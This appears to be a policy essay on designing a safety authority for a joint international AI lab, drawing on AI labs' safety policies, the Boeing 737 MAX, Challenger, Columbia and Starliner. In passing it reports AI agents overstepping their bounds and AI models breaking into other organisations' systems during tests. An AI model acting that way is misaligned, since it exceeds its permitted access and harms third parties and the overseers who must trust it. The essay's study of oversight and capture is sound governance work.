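AI companies' safety policies already depend partly on what their competitors do. In its first scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. A later version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

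OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also permitted weaker requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it would still keep its safeguards "at a more protective level". Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 framework that a safeguard is worth much less if other developers do not adopt it. Meta defined danger by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a capability that a competitor's model already offered would count for less.

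The reasoning behind these clauses can be sound. Let r be the probability that a rival will cause the same harm even if the lab pauses. A pause to carry out a study is then worth its cost only when:

**p × q × H × (1 − r) > C**

If r is 0.6, the study that was worth 50 is worth only 20. But everyone who wants faster approvals now has a reason to claim that r is high, and the evidence for it will usually come from secret intelligence or a competitor's boasts. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, until satellite photographs showed the reverse.

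Competitor clauses can also reinforce one another. If two labs each lower their safeguards towards what they think the other is doing, and each thinks the other is slightly more careless than it really is, both standards will fall, even if neither lab wanted them to.

In September 2026 some AI company leaders called for a shared slowdown. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating across the industry, and then cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".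 A joint lab would bring its members' companies together, but it would still have the same difficulty coordinating a slowdown with any country that stayed outside.

### Limits that are harder to relax

The illustrative lab's governing board already fixes the acceptable risk in advance, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends equally clear thresholds at which development must halt. The board should also publish its limit. The EMA's standard for mRNA may have been firm, but it was confidential, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agency kept to it. In AI, publishing a detailed test for dangerous capabilities might help someone train a model to pass it, so the board could publish the accepted level of risk and give the test details only to a smaller group.

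A threshold does little good if the people it restrains can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic could with its own policy. Requiring a supermajority for any change that allows more risk would protect the threshold when only three or four of the nine member states want faster approvals, but not when all nine do.

A waiting period would still work when all member states want faster approvals. If a looser limit took effect only after ninety days, non-member governments, scientists and the members' own voters would have time to examine the reasons for it. Tighter limits could apply immediately. The board could also confine any looser limit to models whose training had not yet begun, so that nobody could change the rules to get a model already under review approved.

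The wait could be a serious disadvantage if the rival really were close. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Ninety days would use up about half of that lead, and the board would be under great pressure to declare an emergency and skip the wait. An emergency exception would therefore need its own limits, such as automatic expiry and a public roll-call vote of the governments.

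If the board published its reasons for changing a limit, false alarms about a rival would be easier to catch later, if not at the time. It could state the old and new limits, its estimate of r, and how confident it was in that estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the job of tracking adversaries' AI progress to a specialised geopolitics division. In a joint lab, that division should be separate from the executives whose schedule depends on its findings, and it should record its forecasts so that others can check whether it keeps predicting a breakthrough that never comes. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, which would weaken this safeguard most when fear of the rival is greatest.

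Only an agreement with the rival reduces member states' motive to speed up approvals, because a pause would no longer give the rival the lead. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, states would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. The ban would have to cover the rest of the world too, since they expect that an agreement between the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before another developer caught up. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

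The safety authority cannot negotiate a treaty of this kind, and its members would be wrong to assume that one will be signed. But the lab can shorten the negotiations. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dedicated project to develop ways to verify limits on AI, including controls built into the chips. If the lab started that work before any crisis, its members could offer a worried rival more than a promise to slow down.

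## How management wins the authority over through shared goals and control of information

Lab management wants its models approved even when no government is in a hurry, and it can often get that approval without bribes or threats. The reviewers may share management's hopes for the project, and management decides which tests its teams run, which results they report, how much material they send and how late they send it.

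### Reviewers who believe in the project

Engstrom (2013) describes cultural capture as a "creeping colonization of ideas". Little of this would be needed in a joint lab, because the safety authority's members would already share most of management's ideas when they joined. Someone who thinks that nobody should build frontier AI is unlikely to apply for the job. Most members would probably believe that a careful international lab is better than a race between companies. They might then approve a model with doubtful safety because they think it would be more dangerous to let the lab fail and leave the field to careless developers.

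CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has had to judge whether its own work could cause a global catastrophe. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in September 2008, a few critics warned that its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would slowly consume the Earth. CERN asked five physicists to update a safety study from 2003. Four of them (John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann) worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at an institute in Moscow. They found no danger, and a panel of outside scientists who advise CERN's governing council endorsed their report.

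Eric Johnson, an American law professor, criticised this process in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). He proposed that a judge who was hearing a lawsuit against the collider and could not follow the calculations should look at who had made them and under what conditions. Most of the reviewers worked for the lab they were assessing, and many of the physicists qualified to check their work were looking forward to the results.

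Johnson also pointed out that the reassurances kept changing. In 1999 physicists explained that colliders were far too weak to make black holes. Two years later, new theories suggested that the LHC might make many of them, so its defenders argued that the black holes would evaporate at once. After some physicists questioned that, the defenders turned to evidence from stars.

The best reply to Johnson is the evidence from the stars, because people can accept it without trusting CERN. Mangano and Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, published it in 2008. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC's collisions, so any dangerous black holes that the LHC could make should already have formed naturally. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast enough to fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay,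 so Giddings and Mangano also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds, which such black holes would have destroyed long ago.

Any physicist could check this argument. Rainer Plaga, a German physicist, publicly disputed it that August, and Giddings and Mangano answered him within weeks. Publication also gave reviewers more reason to look for errors, since a physicist who found a fatal one would have become famous. That would have partly offset a general wish to see the machine run.

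It is still worth caring who the reviewers are, even when an argument looks conclusive. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2010 paper that used the LHC as an example. The argument itself may contain a mistake, so the full risk is:

**P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed)**

Suppose that an argument, if sound, would leave a risk of one in a billion, but that it has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make the risk one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds about one in a million to the risk, which is a thousand times the risk that the argument describes. Reviewers who don't share the authors' hopes are more likely to find such a flaw.

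A joint AI lab could not publish its safety cases the way Giddings and Mangano published their paper. The evidence would come mostly from tests on a secret model that only the lab's staff could run. Outsiders could not repeat the work, and nobody could become famous for finding an error in it. Johnson's criticism is fairly weak against the LHC's published physics, but it would be much stronger against a safety authority that shared management's hopes and judged confidential evidence.

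### Too little information and too much

Management can mislead the authority without falsifying any results, by showing it only the good ones. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability 80% of the time when the capability is present, and management runs it five times on a dangerous model. If the runs are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss the capability, and management can include only that run in the safety case. If the authority sees all five runs, the chance that none of them shows the capability is about one in 3,000.

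Sending the authority too much information can work as well as sending too little. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how this "information capture", which Tran and colleagues looked for in public comments on AI, can give a company control over a regulator's decisions. Wagner studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution. Companies send the agency letters, comments and technical appendices, and the law requires it to consider everything it receives. Groups with less money drop out because they can't afford to keep reading, so a company can get its way without persuading anybody.

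Wagner blames what she calls filter failure, meaning that the law does nothing to make participants sort and shorten what they send. She argues that a flood of information can work even on officials determined to resist it, unlike forms of capture that depend on winning their sympathy. A flood can also happen without anyone trying to manipulate the system, which isn't capture but leaves the authority just as badly informed.

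AI developers already produce enough material to overwhelm a small oversight body. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents had overstepped their bounds. If the nine-state lab's management gave the five-person authority 30,000 incident records, it could truthfully say that it had disclosed everything. But at five minutes each, the records would take 2,500 hours to read, which is more than twelve weeks of full-time work for all five members.

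### Boeing's delegated unit

The best-documented safety body inside a company is the Boeing unit that certifies aircraft on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme lets manufacturers perform certain regulatory tasks under its supervision, according to the aerospace analysts Forecast International. Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture* dates Boeing's authorisation to 2009. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual company engineers, who reported to it directly. Boeing selected and managed the new unit's members, who numbered about 1,500 by the time of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

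The unit's best-known failure involved MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators from Congress, the Transportation Department and the Justice Department later worked out what the FAA had known.

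| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and called the result catastrophic | Boeing did not pass this on, although some of the unit's members knew |
| 2013 | Staff noted that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, and chose to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system. A member of the unit agreed | The FAA did not learn of this reasoning |
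| Early 2016 | Engineers extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not |
| November 2016 | The chief technical pilot noticed the change in a simulator, and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators | He did not correct what he had told the training officials, who left MCAS out of their 2017 report |

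Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the people who most needed to know did not. The table therefore does not support the claim that Boeing told the FAA nothing. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function, and were so long and fragmented that it was difficult to judge whether the aircraft met the rules. That part of the failure is closer to the flood of information Wagner describes than to concealment.

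In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. But a Texas jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the change to MCAS. Apparently, a hazard can go unreported because a company's employees fail to tell one another about it, without anyone deciding to hide it.

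Members of the unit also felt pressure from their employer. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 39% is a share of respondents rather than of the whole unit, it measures perceived pressure, and the survey was not confined to the MAX. Even so, it is uncomfortably high for people whose job was to act for the regulator.

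FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing too. Congressional investigators described several cases, including one in which managers overruled the agency's specialists about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Boeing could therefore get its way by persuading managers, without winning over every engineer who worked for them.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve new members of the unit, members may talk to it directly, and managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties. Manufacturers must fully disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind a new critical feature before it lets the company's unit take over the review. The law also required a binding safety management standard for manufacturers, which had been voluntary,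 according to a senator's statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

The law also ordered an expert review, which reported in February 2024. According to Koenig (2024), the panel found a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and its workers, and employees who check its aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing had by then reorganised the unit, and the panel thought the new structure was better. But managers could still retaliate through the salaries and furlough (temporary lay-off) rankings of the unit's members, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA agrees with all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation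 Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The case for delegation

Regulators delegate because they lack the staff, and often the knowledge, to do all the work themselves. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. The engineers who know most about a new wing generally work for the company that designed it, and they would lose much of that knowledge if they spent ten years in a government office.

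The safety record also gives delegation some support. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while the FAA was delegating most of its certification work. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control deserve much of the credit, so the record doesn't prove that delegation is safe, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general. A committee that the Transportation Department set up after the MAX crashes concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound, though it recommended improvements.

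Delegation seems to work best on familiar questions. After certifying hundreds of seats and doors, a company's engineers and the regulator both know what a proper test looks like. MCAS was unfamiliar, and the people who understood it best had a reason to describe it as routine. The nine-state lab could reasonably let its developers run well-established tests for the authority, but a frontier model raises many new questions. The authority would have to handle those itself, which would require far more staff than its five members.

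### What AI companies have shown their boards and evaluators

OpenAI's former board complained that it learned important things late or not at all. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In her 2025 biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that he told the directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

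OpenAI rejected Toner's interpretation. Its new chairman, Bret Taylor, cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal. That finding is compatible with Toner's complaint that the board lacked accurate information. The board could dismiss the chief executive, a power most safety bodies will never have, but it still depended on him for much of what it knew.

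Outside evaluators work under different limits. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and called its findings preliminary. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI gave METR much more information, including the model's written reasoning and answers to a checklist about how it had trained the model. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams also required review and approval of METR's report, a condition that METR said applied to none of its other published reports. A joint lab could easily cite security as grounds for offering its authority more access in exchange for the right to approve what it publishes.

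Recent accidents show how much the discovery of an accident depends on who decides to look for it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a timeline of cases in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. The AI company Hugging Face noticed an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own models.

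Google may have had good reasons to wait, such as giving the three companies time to repair their systems. But a safety authority ruling on the next model in July would have needed to know about the intrusions, and it could not have counted on a newspaper to ask about them. OpenAI's case is worse in one respect, because management cannot report what it has not yet discovered. An authority that relied only on honest disclosure would have missed both cases.

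### A standards body designed by the companies it would assess

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety body for themselves, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed the plan on 24 September 2026 and reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

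*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The article adds that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce these standards. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the companies had not decided whether the body should test models itself.

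The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Most brokers must join FINRA by law, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve its rules. The AI version would lack these advantages, so a company that disliked a finding could ignore it or leave.

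The argument for letting the companies go ahead is much like the argument for delegation. According to ETV Bharat, industry insiders doubt that the government's own testing centre has enough expertise or money. Some of the possible recruits have also shown independence. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same story, lists METR's founder, Beth Barnes, among the candidates for scientific adviser, though the companies had not yet approached everyone they were considering. Even an independent adviser would be weak if the body ran no tests and relied on what its founders chose to send.

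Rivals worry about the opposite, that the founders would be strict with everyone else. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of assessments, but could fall under the standards later if their models became capable enough, by which time the three founders would have written the rules. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for regulation. An industry body could therefore be lenient with its founders and strict with newcomers, much as Stigler would have predicted.

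California published recommendations on 18 November under which the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing at every stage of training and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state is preparing a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. The federal approach leaves more to the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire their own external auditors by the end of 2026.

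### Seeing the results and choosing the tests

The most direct answer to selective reporting is to give the authority the raw results. Every test could automatically write its log to a store that management cannot edit and the authority can search at any time. The authority would then see all five runs in the earlier example, not just the clean one. This would let more people see sensitive results, which adds some risk of a leak. The authority would also need software and staff to search the logs, or it would have more material than it could review.

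Wagner's remedy for excessive information is to make the sender sort it. The lab could limit the main safety case to, say, fifty pages, and require a named executive to sign a list of every known result that counts against it. Management could attach as much supporting material as it liked, but a serious failure reported only in an appendix would count as undisclosed. A late result would push back the authority's decision date, so management would gain nothing by sending it the night before.

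Complete logs don't help if management never ran the tests that might produce unwelcome results. The authority therefore needs to run its own tests, with its own staff and a share of the lab's computing power guaranteed by the founding treaty. It should keep some of these tests secret from developers, though it would still need their help to understand an unfamiliar model. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in his November 2026 essay, proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". The authority's staff should have at least that much access.

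### Rotation, outsiders and penalties

Rotating reviewers addresses the problem of shared goals by limiting how long they work with the same developers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had personally audited the factory before, and also if the factory was paying for the audit. These results are correlations from a different industry, but they fit what capture theory predicts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already limits how long an inspector may be stationed at one power plant.

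A member who leaves after three years takes knowledge the authority may badly need. Frequent rotation would also give the nine governments more vacancies to fill and more departing members who hope for a job at home. The authority could instead appoint reviewers for a single long term and rotate them between the lab's research teams. This would weaken friendships with particular developers without creating more appointments, although reviewers and developers would still share an interest in the whole lab's success.

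Outside reviewers can help with that, as long as management doesn't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but the result is still a good reason to doubt the value of auditors whom AI companies hire themselves.

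In the joint lab, the authority could pay outside reviewers from a fixed budget and draw them from a pool of people who already have security clearances. Some should come from outside AI, such as statisticians or aviation investigators. They may know little about training a model, but they can recognise a missing test run and have no career in AI to protect. The pool would be small, and its membership would again depend on whoever granted the clearances.

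Penalties for management that withholds results, like those for a member that hides a finding, must be larger when discovery is less likely. If the authority's own tests raised the chance of catching management from one in ten to one in two, a penalty one fifth as large would be enough to deter it. Fining the lab would be pointless because the member states fund it and would in effect be paying themselves. Instead, the executives who signed the list of adverse results should be dismissed and banned from similar work if they left out results they knew about or deliberately avoided learning. A stricter rule that punished every omission would encourage them to send the authority everything they had.

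## Schedule pressure and safety dissent: Challenger, Columbia and AI releases

A safety authority can see every test result and still approve a dangerous model if the results are ambiguous and the release date is close. The losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia are the best-documented examples of this kind of failure, because investigators questioned the people involved and published their memos and emails. Both times, engineers identified the hazard before it killed anyone, but managers under schedule pressure decided that the evidence was too weak to act on.

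### The eve of the Challenger launch

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and the contractor Morton Thiokol built them. The designers had not expected gas to reach the O-rings, but from early 1984 it scorched or leaked past them on more than half of flights.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the evening of 27 January 1986. NASA had put off that day's launch because of crosswinds, and the forecast for the next morning's attempt was about 26°F (−3°C). At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers in Utah began explaining their worries by telephone to officials at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida.

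Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints quickly. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985, had left jet-black soot behind O-rings in two joints. In bench tests that year, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

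The engineers' case had an obvious weakness, because a launch at 75°F had also left soot behind an O-ring. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, nevertheless recommended against launching below 53°F. That limit was the lowest temperature they had experience with, since nobody had calculated the temperature at which a seal would fail.

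A better chart would have helped the managers. They looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, and the damage seemed to occur at all temperatures. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. Picking the four coldest after seeing the data makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is. Neither NASA nor Thiokol made this comparison before the launch.

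NASA's officials disliked the recommendation. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. Some evidence supported him, as an O-ring had sealed in time in two tests at 30°F, although in a test device rather than a real joint.

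Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager present, Jerald Mason, then said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without asking the engineers again. They relied partly on tests in which an O-ring had sealed even with an eighth of an inch cut out of it.

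At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay until officials told him the decision was not his concern. The next morning a joint failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The launch director and three other senior officials later testified they had never heard about Thiokol's objections.

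### From proving safety to proving danger

Lund told the investigators that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening it had to convince Marshall that they weren't, a change he did not notice until days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such proof was impossible because damaged seals had held on earlier flights.

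Suppose everyone in a launch review thinks a seal has a 90% chance of holding. They won't launch if they must be 99.9% sure that it will hold, but with the same estimate they will launch if they must be 99.9% sure that it will fail before they can call off the launch. For any estimate between those two thresholds, the decision depends on whether the reviewers have to prove that the seal will hold or that it will fail.

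The burden of proof had been shifting for some time. In July 1985, after hot gas had burned through one O-ring and damaged its backup, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which meant that no shuttle should fly until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row. His superiors did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's rules required the project to tell them. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem even though nobody had fixed it. Asked why, a Thiokol engineer answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but five days before the launch Marshall's staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so it did not come up in the final review.

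NASA's safety staff should have caught the problem before Challenger launched. The Rogers Commission titled its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program" because witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before, and there was none on the team that ran the countdown. The safety staff were silent because they took no part in the decision, rather than because they had objected and been overruled.

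Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director of engineering, whose hardware he was supposed to check. At NASA headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20, but only two worked on shuttle reliability and quality, one for 25% of their time and the other for 10%. NASA had cut safety staff after declaring the shuttle "operational" in 1982, just as it was trying to fly more often. Nobody tracked the O-ring damage from flight to flight, though Marshall's head of reliability later said the pattern "jumps off the page".

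### Columbia and the missing photographs

Seventeen years later, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2011), the foam was up to 27 inches long and struck the wing at more than 400 miles per hour. It made a hole that let in hot gas during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

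The original design did not allow the tank to shed any foam. Foam or other debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, though, and managers came to see the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece came off the same part of the tank and struck a booster. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, earlier losses of this kind had been classed as "in-flight anomalies", which the programme had to resolve. This time managers only assigned someone to study the cause, and they let the deadline move to after Columbia's flight.

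NASA's safety office helped justify continuing to fly by estimating a 99% chance that the next tank would not lose foam there. The office had left out several known losses and all the flights without usable pictures. The board counted the losses and put the rate at about one flight in ten.

Engineers noticed the strike the day after launch and soon wanted photographs of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. On 22 January two shuttle managers asked the military for help without going through the proper channels. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, but she did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. None of those she asked did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

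She was partly concerned about time, because turning the shuttle to face the cameras would have interrupted its experiments. According to a colleague's notes, she also said that nobody could do anything about damage even if they found it. A later analysis for the investigators found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very difficult but feasible. Nobody in the chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

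The engineers learned that they would need to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. They could hardly do that, because they wanted the pictures in order to find out how bad the damage was. NASA's head of safety heard about the idea and deferred to the shuttle managers. In 1988, by contrast, after debris had struck the shuttle Atlantis, mission control immediately asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. (Columbia was not carrying an arm in 2003.)

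The schedule pressure on Columbia's last flight came from a launch planned for more than a year later. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the space station, on 19 February 2004, and it risked losing political support for the station if it was late. The date was realistic when NASA set it in 2001, but by late summer 2002, after delays, NASA had to fly ten missions in less than 16 months to meet it. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior officials told the board that they had felt no undue pressure, but many of their staff said the opposite, and the board believed the staff.

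The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a much stronger safety organisation than the one the Rogers Commission had criticised. In its chapter on safety culture, the Board instead concluded that safety offices depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which made it harder for them to act as independent advisers. A safety official who stopped a flight would be opposing the people who funded the office.

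### Gradual acceptance or a deliberate trade

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance". When something happens that the design does not allow, people study it, find a reason to accept it and treat it as normal the next time. Each step is small and follows the organisation's procedures. Vaughan argues that the managers who launched Challenger were mostly doing what their colleagues expected of them and did not think they were gambling with lives.

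The other account is that managers knew about the danger and accepted it to stay on schedule. The Rogers Commission came closer to this view. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. It also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer".

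Vaughan's explanation fits the early years of the O-ring problem well. In February 1985 Thiokol found that cold made leaks more likely, but still called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". By the time the analysis reached NASA's top review, someone had cut it from 18 pages to one that did not mention temperature. That spring an O-ring eroded by 0.171 inches, more than twice the predicted maximum, and the flights continued. Mulloy does not seem to have been hiding a known danger, since he had personally asked for a full history of the damage.

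Her explanation is less convincing for the last six months before the launch. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life", so the damage no longer seemed normal to everyone. On the final night the managers heard a clear recommendation not to launch and changed the standard of proof until they could reject it. Though there is no evidence that any of them expected the crew to die, they seem to have talked themselves into believing the launch was safe enough, and the schedule made that easier.

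Columbia's managers also understood the danger in general terms. Ham asked by email whether they could say that foam was never heavy enough to endanger the shuttle, and one of the managers who had sought the pictures answered "NO". But they expected this strike to cause only minor damage and gave up the best chance to check. By then NASA had been flying with foam damage for more than twenty years. In a volume of its own history, NASA (2006) credits Vaughan with helping to persuade the Columbia investigators to give organisational causes as much weight as technical ones.

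Normalization is capture only if someone encourages it to get approvals. An authority that gradually accepted more failed tests could make the same mistakes as a captured one without anyone trying to influence it.

### Starliner

In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts to the space station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, a chance to see whether the agency had learned from the shuttle accidents. Thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it temporarily could not manoeuvre properly. The flight was planned for eight to 14 days but lasted 93, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

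Investigators finished their report on Starliner's crewed test flight in November 2025, and NASA released it in February 2026 under a new administrator, Jared Isaacman (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*). Isaacman said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, at NASA as well as Boeing. The investigators found leaders "overly risk-tolerant", and Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). The investigators also concluded that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions (WOGX, *Boeing Starliner*). NASA had not classified the flight as a serious mishap at the time, and Isaacman admitted there had been internal pressure to keep Boeing on track.

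NASA did much better when it had to decide how to bring the astronauts home. Boeing was confident that Starliner could carry them safely, but NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave. In August 2024 NASA decided against using the capsule because of this uncertainty, which kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. Starliner landed safely without a crew, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA's desire for two providers had pushed it to take risks with Starliner, but having a second provider also made caution easier because there was another way home.

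### Testing time at AI companies

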